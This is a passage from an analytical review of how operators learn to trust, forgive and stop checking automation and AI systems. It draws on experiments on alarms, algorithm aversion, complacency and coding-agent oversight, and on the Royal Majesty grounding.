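Trust can also leave operators with less evidence to learn from. In the last of Lee's four experiments, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, and Muir and Moray found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less. Operators who trust automation too much therefore see less of the evidence that could correct their trust.

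An AI assistant that handles grammar, travel and pictures through one text box doesn't have separate parts, like pumps, that users can judge individually. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants' opinions of the assistant carried over from one task to the next. Those who ended a task believing the assistant 10 points more accurate began the next one with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Once the researchers accounted for that belief, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task did not help predict the new estimate.

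Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as a departure from rational belief, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks and doing well at one is usually some evidence of doing well at another. But the carry-over could easily mislead people here. Someone impressed by the assistant's answers to the picture questions would start the grammar task trusting it too much, because it was wrong seven times in ten on that task.

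Such generalizing can do harm, depending on how a machine's abilities are distributed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that a better model can give worse results if it leads people to expect too much. In their example, one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second model can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but not on single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. A user who has correctly worked out the first model's limits gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets all ten right. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may assume it can do all the mathematics, give it all 30 questions and get ten wrong, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

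Vafa and colleagues then measured how people generalize from one answer to another question. Survey participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and estimated again. The questions came from tests covering 79 subjects and tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They generalized more cautiously than the carry-over between tasks in Biswas and colleagues' study would suggest, perhaps because they had seen one answer instead of ten.

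When people did revise their estimates, they followed patterns that a statistical model could predict. They were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (an average predicted probability of 46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent). But their revised estimates did not always match what language models could do. For example, Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which positions football players held after a series of swaps. People then became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong.

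Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well their performance matched what people were predicted to expect of them. GPT-4, the largest model, scored best when wrong answers and missed opportunities counted equally, but worst when the user would rely on a model only if at least 99 percent sure it would be right. Scores at that threshold differed little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392, and the analysis predicted people's beliefs instead of asking them about each model. Current models are also far more capable than those eight, so the ranking is out of date. The underlying problem remains, because a machine can still fail at a task that people would think easier than the one it has just done.

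### When the machine changes

The order of successes and failures doesn't affect the simple Bayesian learner's estimate, which is 0.91 after twenty successes and one failure whether the failure comes first or last. People are more sensitive to order. Biswas and colleagues cite research by Schreiner and others in which people often gave the latest outcome too much weight. An error at the end of a session would then reduce trust more than the same error at the start. Rittenberg and colleagues cite work by Sanchez and others suggesting that an earlier pattern of errors can also influence people after the machine's reliability has changed.

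Rittenberg and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving two groups the same levels of reliability in opposite orders. Participants saw an image of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and decided which colour was more common, with a recommendation from an automated aid. The task was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for 53 people and fell from 100 to 50 percent for another 45.

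Trust fell in both groups. In the group with the worsening aid, it held up for a while and then declined. In the other group, it declined steadily even though the aid was improving. That aid's average accuracy to date rose from 50 percent after the first block to 75 percent after the last, so a learner who counted successes would have come to trust it more. Participants' accuracy rose with the aid's, so they were probably following its advice at least some of the time, even as they reported less and less trust in it.

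Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that the aid started out so poor that trust could not recover. To test this, they recruited 49 more people and gave them an aid that was 70 percent accurate at first and reached 100 percent by the fourth block. Trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. This supports their explanation, and they advise against putting automation into use before it is reasonably reliable. However, the new group took part separately, without random assignment. Its members also trusted the aid less in the first block than the people whose aid was right only half the time, which a bad first impression of the aid's accuracy cannot explain.

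Participants in the experiment never found out whether they or the aid had been right. They could compare its recommendation only with their own impression of a picture that was almost evenly split, so even a perfect aid would often have seemed wrong. In both experiments, trust followed the aid's reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own judgement, possibly because people who feel able to do a task also feel able to judge the machine's answers. The results may therefore reflect how people learn without feedback more than the effect of early errors.

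Drivers get clearer signals, but not every signal means the car has failed. A highly automated car may ask the driver to take over because it is approaching conditions it was not designed for, or it may malfunction in conditions it should be able to handle. In a simulator experiment with 31 participants, trust grew as the automated drive went on, dipped after either kind of event, and recovered when the drive continued without further trouble. Drivers therefore trusted the car less for a while even when it had worked as intended by alerting them before it reached a limit.

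In a second simulator experiment, some drivers received training beforehand in which they learned why malfunctions happen and experienced how the car would respond to one. Their trust did not dip when a malfunction came. It is hard to tell why the other drivers' trust recovered, because a trust rating would look the same whether they had learned that the problem was limited to particular conditions or had simply gone back to their earlier opinion of the car.

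Software updates add a further difficulty because they can change which errors a machine makes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using an online game in which players sorted objects into defective and not defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and players could either accept it or give up the chance of a reward to get a correct answer. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players couldn't get better at the task itself. But Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as always being wrong about blue squares, and players could learn it because they saw the result of every decision.

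At first Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so players who accepted every answer earned nothing on average. To profit, they had to learn where it was wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received an update that raised its accuracy to 85 percent. Teams did better when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced errors in new places, players had to learn the pattern again, and their teams did worse than teams that received no update.

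The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose Marvin is wrong about every blue square and right about everything else, and a player has learned to accept all its other answers.

| Marvin's errors | What the player does | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, all on blue squares | Accepts everything except blue squares | 3.2 cents |
| 15 percent, all on small blue squares | Keeps the old rule | 3.2 cents |
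| 15 percent, none on blue squares | Keeps the old rule | 0.2 cents |

In the last row, the player still accepts 80 percent of the answers, but 15 of every 80 accepted answers are now wrong. The right ones earn 2.6 cents per object and the wrong ones lose 2.4. Although Marvin has improved, the player's experience has lost almost all its value.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining can produce this kind of change. They trained programs to predict which hospital patients would die, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The second version of one program was better overall but correctly predicted only 40 percent of the cases that the first had got right. Penalising new errors during training made updates more compatible, but a large penalty reduced accuracy somewhat. The game was simple and its players were online workers with no professional stake in it. But the conditions were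 favourable for learning, with immediate feedback and a regular pattern of errors, and an update could still undo what people had learned.

### What long use teaches

People who work with a machine may have years to learn about it, rather than the hours that laboratory participants get. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience of a system called Automated Route Setting. The system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which should go first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate its decisions. They can block it on a section of track or set a route themselves before it acts.

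An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. On average, signallers spent 48 percent of the time only monitoring and 9 percent intervening. Monitoring time ranged from 16 to 73 percent among individuals, even though Balfe and colleagues compared people at the same workstations at the same time of day.

The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and they trusted it more. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they rated the system, although competence had been the main basis of trust in Muir and Moray's plant. Balfe and colleagues suggest that safety-critical automation is already so reliable that trust depends on other qualities.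 Signallers' understanding was not linked to how much time they spent monitoring.

These comparisons involved groups of five and eight people. With 19 statements, chance alone would produce about one significant difference, but there were seven. The direction of cause is less certain. Signallers who understood the system may have needed to intervene less, or those who intervened less may have had fewer chances to discover that they misunderstood it. Nobody tested whether their understanding was correct. Some people with at least five years' experience found the system less predictable than their colleagues did, which suggests that operators can use a system for years and still learn different things about it.

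Coding agents, which write and change software for their users, are newer but leave detailed records. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 on data from the AI developer Anthropic about its agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users.

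This could be a sign of learning. Experienced users may have stopped approving each step because they knew when to step in. But users also need to interrupt an agent to stop it once it no longer asks for permission, so the rise in interruptions may follow from the drop in approvals. Anthropic points out in its report, which The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the default settings required manual approval. Some users may simply have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start. A test of learning would need to measure whether users interrupted at the right moments, which these figures don't show.

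Approvals are weak evidence of what users know about an agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine actions, so a user who had studied the agent closely and one who had stopped reading the requests might both approve nearly everything. Many users now start in a mode that lets the agent work longer without interruption, so future data on autonomy will also reflect Anthropic's choice of settings.

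In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people over time, analysing 11,429 of their reviews. Each person had assessed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. Reviewers gave approval in 27.9 percent of the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent of the last tenth. Over the same span, the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28 percent less often.

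Approvals of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers were inspecting the code less, because they would have expected well-founded trust to increase approvals without reducing comments. That inference is weak, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on, however carefully they look. Developers updated all four of the main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the code improved. The data show that experience changed reviewers' decisions, but not whether it improved them.

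Users who have learned where an agent is weak should give it more autonomy on some activities than on others. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. This seems to reflect a general attitude to agents more than knowledge of their abilities, though some developers may have found their agent about equally good at everything they asked of it.

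Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described adjusting their oversight to the task's risk and complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they had. One became more cautious after reading other people's "horror stories" about agents. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline, which suggests that someone who knows an agent's weaknesses may still be too busy to act on that knowledge.

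### What experience has to supply

Even a perfect learner can miss a weakness that rarely shows. The machine in the earlier example gets every routine case right but only 75 percent of unusual ones. If one case in 20 is unusual, an operator will typically meet five unusual cases in 100, and there is a 24 percent chance that the machine gets all five right. An operator who has seen 100 successes and no failures will expect a reliability of 99 percent by the Bayesian formula. That is very close to the true overall figure of 98.75 percent, but far too high for the unusual cases.

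Counting the unusual cases separately would help. After five successes in five unusual cases, the estimate would be 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, which is still too high but gives the operator good reason to watch the next one. However, the operator can only keep separate counts if they can recognize an unusual case. Players in Bansal and colleagues' game could do this because they saw each object's colour and shape. Bansal and colleagues also found that Marvin's errors were easier to learn when they depended on fewer features and did not occur at random.

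The operator also has to find out when the machine was wrong. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer after every trial, but operators don't get this feedback in most work. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review. A reviewer who misses such a bug will remember the case as a success. If a machine is right 90 percent of the time and its operator notices only half its errors, it will appear to be right 95 percent of the time, and further use will only make the operator more certain of that wrong figure.

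Operators can therefore learn a weakness from use only if it shows up often enough, they find out about the errors, and they can recognize similar cases in future. They also need to know when an update has made their experience out of date. Where ordinary work doesn't supply this information, someone has to provide it by testing the machine, tracing later failures back to its output, or demonstrating rare faults in training.

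## Which errors do operators forgive?

The proposal expects operators to tolerate a machine's faults, but people forgive some errors much more readily than others. Forgiving an error here means continuing to trust or use the machine after seeing the error. That is sensible when the errors do less harm than going without the machine would. But people may also forgive an error, or refuse to, for reasons unrelated to the harm it does, such as how obvious it was or whether they could influence the result. Operators who do this may stop using a useful machine or keep using a dangerous one.

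### Why operators ignore alarms

Suppose an alarm at the pasteurization plant detects 95 percent of real faults but also sounds in 5 percent of cases where nothing is wrong. One case in 100 involves a real fault. Over 10,000 cases, the alarm's record looks like this:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

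Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16 percent, while silence is correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. The alarm's overall accuracy of 95 percent does not show this difference, and an alarm that never sounded would be 99 percent accurate.

Whether the operator should respond depends on how much loss the errors cause. Suppose stopping the pump for a real fault prevents a loss of 100 units, so responding to all 95 real alarms prevents a loss of 9,500. If a needless stop loses 10 units, stopping for every false alarm loses 4,950, and stopping every time is better than ignoring the alarm. If a needless stop loses 30 units, stopping for every false alarm loses 14,850, and ignoring the alarm is better. The operator could also check the temperature first. If each check loses 5 units, checking all 590 alarms loses 2,950, which is better than either stopping every time or ignoring the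 alarm. Ignoring the alarm is best only if a needless stop loses more than about 19 units and a check loses more than about 16.

Designers usually make alarms sensitive because they assume that a missed event is worse than a false alarm, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. The resulting false alarms can lead operators to ignore real ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The article also cites work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only if false alarms are fairly rare.

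Operators respond to how often an alarm is right. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and found that people more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were real, and more often accepted silence without checking when silence was more trustworthy. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. They adjusted to alarms and to silence separately, and their behaviour moved toward a theoretical optimum as they gained experience. In further work, participants accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to tracking. Operators therefore tolerate errors according to their consequences, at least in a task with frequent feedback and a score to maximize.

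Fighter pilots showed some of the same judgement when the simulated stakes were much higher. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 2010) describes an experiment from the 1990s in which US Air Force pilots flew missions in a realistic F-16 simulator. A sensor with two levels of automation warned them of incoming missiles, with one of three false alarm rates depending on the condition. As false alarms increased, pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. But even pilots who expressed little trust in it chose to keep some automation on. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of drawbacks and benefits, since detecting missiles unaided was difficult and dangerous.

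More false alarms still made pilots slower to react to warnings, and more missiles hit their aircraft. Pilots were right to value the sensor despite its errors, but those who moved to the lower level of automation may have reduced its role too far, because the higher level improved survival in the scenarios tested.

### False alarms and misses

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, studied false alarms and misses in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures. When the automated aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Someone who expects misses has to keep watching the gauges, which leaves less attention for the other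 tasks.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects were separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target and pressed a button whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right on 60 percent of trials. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

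| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Average response to a real fault with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100 percent | 56 percent | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 56 percent | 100 percent | 1.69 seconds |

People without an aid took 0.91 seconds on comparable trials. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower, probably because they checked the gauge before responding, which was reasonable when nearly half the alarms were false. They still agreed with 35 percent of the false alarms, whereas people with the miss-prone aid agreed with only 5 percent of its misses.

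The false-alarm group's behavior while the alarm was silent is harder to justify. Their aid never missed a fault, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet during these silent periods they tracked the target less well than people with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms had reduced their reliance as well as their compliance.

Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A false alarm is obvious and often annoying, while a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms may lower an operator's opinion of the whole aid. The false-alarm group also heard more alerts, which could have been distracting in themselves.

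Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, addressed the first explanation by making the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with help from a collision-avoidance aid. False alarms and misses now reduced trust by similar amounts, but people still complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. Two operators who give an aid the same trust rating can therefore behave in opposite ways. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment with 88 people, the false alarm rate likewise affected compliance but not reliance. How much false alarms also reduce reliance on the aid's silence may depend on how noticeable the false alarms are.

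Yamani (2025), one of Jackson's co-authors, notes that earlier experiments used unrealistically high error rates of around 30 percent. An operator who sees one error a month may not develop the same habits. The results are still worth taking seriously, partly because, as the base-rate example shows, false alarms can outnumber real ones even when an aid is right in 95 percent of cases.

Experience outside the laboratory also seems to affect how people treat alarms. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) used a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. People who had operated agricultural vehicles were less likely to rely on the system's alarms than people who had not. They may have remembered nuisance alarms from real machines, or been more confident that they could spot obstacles themselves.

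### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that people do better without a diagnostic aid if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) in *Separation Management*, Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made a statistically significant difference, for better or worse, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent.

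Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance and obtained this line:

effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

An aid that is right 80 percent of the time should improve performance by about 1.0 standard deviation, a measure of how much performance varies, and one that is right 60 percent of the time should worsen it by about 0.4. The break-even point is 65 percent, close to the original estimate, but its confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent.

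The evidence for any particular cut-off is thin. Reliability explained only 24 percent of the variation in the effects. All the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group using similar tasks, and without those studies the data would contain no break-even point. In one of them, the gauge experiment, the false-alarm-prone aid worsened performance by more than two standard deviations. The equally reliable miss-prone aid worsened one measure by about one standard deviation and improved another by about 0.4. In a visual search task from a different study, an aid that was right only 67 percent of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations.

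Measured reliability also depends on which cases the researcher counts. Rein and colleagues asked whether a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show on the main radar display. It passed comfortably if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone, but failed if they didn't. The pasteurization alarm has the same problem, since most of its 95 percent accuracy comes from staying silent when nothing is wrong. The 70 percent figure is therefore a reasonable warning against poor aids, but an operator cannot use it to judge whether a particular aid's errors are worth tolerating.

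### Failures at easy tasks

Operators are less forgiving when a machine fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to detect targets with help from an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. In the second, it made errors on only the difficult trials or on both kinds, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. People who saw the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

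As in Vafa and colleagues' calculus example, a machine that fails at an easy task may still do well at a harder one. Reacting most strongly to easy failures can also lead an operator to judge errors by how visible they are instead of how much harm they do. Consider two aids that each handle 100 cases:

| Aid | Errors | Cost of each error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes obvious errors | 10, all corrected by the operator | 1 unit of effort | 10 |
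| Makes hidden errors | 3, none noticed | 30 units of damage | 90 |

The aid with obvious errors looks worse but does far less harm. An operator who rejects its advice on difficult cases because of those errors loses help where it is most useful. Rejecting the advice would be right only if errors on easy cases were a sign that the aid was also poor at difficult ones.

More recent experiments have extended the finding to a forecasting model and a large language model. People were more likely to avoid either one after a blatant mistake than after a mistake that was equally wrong but harder to spot. They responded in much the same way to another person's blatant mistake. Some reactions that look like prejudice against machines may therefore be due to how obvious the error was.

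Operators' own performance also affects how much their trust changes after good or bad advice. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants tried to recognize images they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, they gave an answer, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and then rated their trust. Wrong advice reduced trust more if the final answer was also wrong, and perhaps slightly more if the first answer had been right. Correct advice raised trust more if the first answer had been wrong.

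Some of this makes sense, because advice is most valuable to someone who would otherwise be wrong. But wrong advice is equally good evidence that the aid is unreliable whether or not the person follows it. An operator who forgives every error that happened to do no harm could be unprepared for a harmful one.

### When an explanation makes errors acceptable

Knowing why a machine fails can make operators more tolerant of its failures. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

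An explanation of a machine's errors is useful if it helps the operator recognize where they will occur, but it doesn't reduce the error rate. Suppose an aid tends to mistake shadows for soldiers. An operator who knows this can check pictures with heavy shadow and rely on the aid for the rest. If the operator instead finds the errors understandable and trusts the aid more on every picture, the explanation has encouraged misuse. Madhavan and colleagues recommended giving operators specific information about what an aid can't do, so that they can compare its accuracy with their own.

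### Do people forgive machines less than humans?

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how willing people were to use a statistical algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Across five studies, participants predicted real outcomes such as the success of MBA students and the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. Before choosing whose forecasts to rely on, some participants saw the algorithm's forecasts, some saw a human's, and others saw both or neither.

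Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. They were less tolerant of the algorithm's errors even though the alternative they chose made larger ones.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that the result concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although many people have since cited it as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. In their experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg and colleagues call this tendency algorithm appreciation. It weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less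 accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible, because people may begin with high expectations of an algorithm and react strongly when it fails to meet them. A 2025 paper, *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, notes that most experiments in which people receive advice before giving a final answer have found either algorithm appreciation or no difference between human and algorithmic advice. Participants in these experiments can follow the advice in part, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose one forecaster over another. Operators who work with a machine every day will see it make mistakes, so the 2015 result seems closer to their situation, although they may have more freedom in how they respond.

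People can doubt a machine without rejecting it. In two experiments reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), participants looked for bone fractures in X-rays and received advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human. They took longer to respond when they thought it came from an algorithm. The extra time could reflect reluctance to accept the advice or more careful study of the image, and a supervisor would want only the more careful study from an operator.

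People judge machines' mistakes more harshly than humans' partly because they believe machines don't improve. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. Telling them that an algorithm could learn made them less averse to it. People usually expect a junior colleague to get better with practice, so operators who treat a machine as a subordinate may expect the same of it. That expectation would justify more patience with a machine that learns, but not with a fixed program, which will repeat the same mistake until someone changes it.

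### The effect of being allowed to adjust the answer

People are also more forgiving when they can change a machine's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid people for accurate forecasts and offered them an imperfect algorithm to use. People were considerably more likely to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. They were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were.

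The amount by which people could change the forecasts made surprisingly little difference. If they wanted to correct errors, they should have valued a large adjustment more than a small one. If a forecast is 30 points too high and the user can change it by at most 5, even the best correction leaves an error of 25. People accepted such narrow limits, which suggests that they cared about having some say in the answer, regardless of whether it improved accuracy.

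The tolerance helped in these experiments because the algorithm generally forecast better than its users. It would be harmful if a small adjustment also persuaded people to use an algorithm that forecast worse than they did. Supervisors can amend a subordinate's work, so operators who see automation as a subordinate may also accept it more readily. But a supervisor who rewords a sentence in every report can still miss a wrong figure in the table.

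## Why do operators stop checking automation that usually works?

Operators who accept a machine's help and forgive its errors still have to catch the errors that matter. Most checks of a reliable machine find nothing, which gives operators a reason, sometimes a good one, to stop checking.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs:

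error rate × loss from an error × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose a missed error loses 200 units, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and each check takes effort worth 2 units. When the machine is wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 160 units, so checking is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong in more than 1.25 percent of cases (2/160).

If the machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the operator should check all of them. Over 1,000 cases the checks cost 2,000 units and catch 16 of the 20 errors, which saves 3,200. But an operator who believes that either the loss or the error rate is half its true size will stop:

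| What the operator believes | Error rate | Loss | Expected saving per check | Decision at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 2 percent | 200 | 3.2 | Check |
| Errors do less harm | 2 percent | 100 | 1.6 | Stop |
| Errors are rarer | 1 percent | 200 | 1.6 | Stop |

Both mistakes are easy to make because the errors an operator has seen so far may have been harmless, and others may have gone unnoticed.

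A lucky run can have the same effect. The simple Bayesian learner described earlier puts the error rate below 1.25 percent after 79 successes in a row. A machine that is wrong in 2 percent of cases has about a 20 percent chance of starting with such a run. The learner would then stop checking and might never see the errors that would show this was a mistake. The rule doesn't account for this danger because it includes only the benefit of possibly catching an error now, not the benefit of learning more about the machine.

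The burden of a check also depends on the operator's other work. If that work raises the burden from 2 units to 4, the break-even error rate doubles to 2.5 percent, and the operator should leave the same machine unchecked.

### What the monitoring experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the effect of competing work in 1993. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel tanks while an automatic system dealt with faults on a set of gauges. They had to step in whenever it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others, but the average was the same for both groups.

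After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of its failures, compared with 82 percent among people whose system varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were evidently easy enough to see. The automation in this experiment failed far more often than real cockpit automation does, so the percentages don't carry over to cockpits, where operators have even less reason to expect a failure.

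Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this and later work and explained complacency as an effect of attention. It appears when several tasks compete and operators shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. A closely related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which the operator follows advice that other available information contradicts.

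Some people who make commission errors look at the information that contradicts the automation's advice but follow the advice anyway, apparently without taking in what they have seen. Such a check takes as much effort as any other but has almost no chance of catching the error. A log of where operators looked or which screens they opened can therefore overstate how much they checked.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both experts and novices are prone to complacency and automation bias, and practice alone does not cure complacency. In their account, each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer, even if the operator never decides to trust the machine more.

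### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty*, the cruise ship in the earlier example of misuse, left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and does not allow for wind or current. It chirped briefly and showed the change in small letters on its display. The autopilot kept using the estimated position as if it came from satellites, while wind and current pushed the ship west.

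The officers on watch plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver. The bridge also had a receiver for Loran-C, an independent system of radio beacons. Comparing the two positions would have exposed the error, but the officers did not do this. An automatic check also missed the error because it compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and the two now agreed.

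On the second evening the ship was due to pass a line of buoys that marked the route to Boston. The chief officer saw an object on the radar about where the first buoy should have been and took it for that buoy, but it was a different one that marked a wreck. The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the second buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the planned route, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer kept to the course on the display.

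The ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, roughly 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board was killed or injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The officers made both kinds of error. They assumed the GPS was working because there was no obvious alarm, and they followed its position even when buoys, lights and the colour of the water contradicted it. They also made the effort to plot their position every hour, but this could not reveal a GPS fault because they copied the positions from the GPS.

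In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause. It also faulted the company for failing to train them properly in the system, as well as the design of the bridge equipment and the procedures for using it. A display that clearly showed when the system was using dead reckoning would have made the fault much easier to catch.

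### More automation, harder falls

The *Royal Majesty* had a highly automated bridge, and some researchers think that made the failure worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. (DOA means degree of automation, or how much of the work the machine does.) A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but harm their performance more when it makes a mistake.

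Their evidence is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking by results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What more automation was compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
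| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with worse performance after a breakdown and poorer situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next. The drop in performance after a breakdown was steepest, at −0.90, when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. At the pasteurization plant, this would mean replacing a display that warns of a falling temperature with a controller that slows the pump. The operator would no longer have to follow the temperature to choose the pump speed, and so can lose track of it. However, only six experiments covered this change, and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown.

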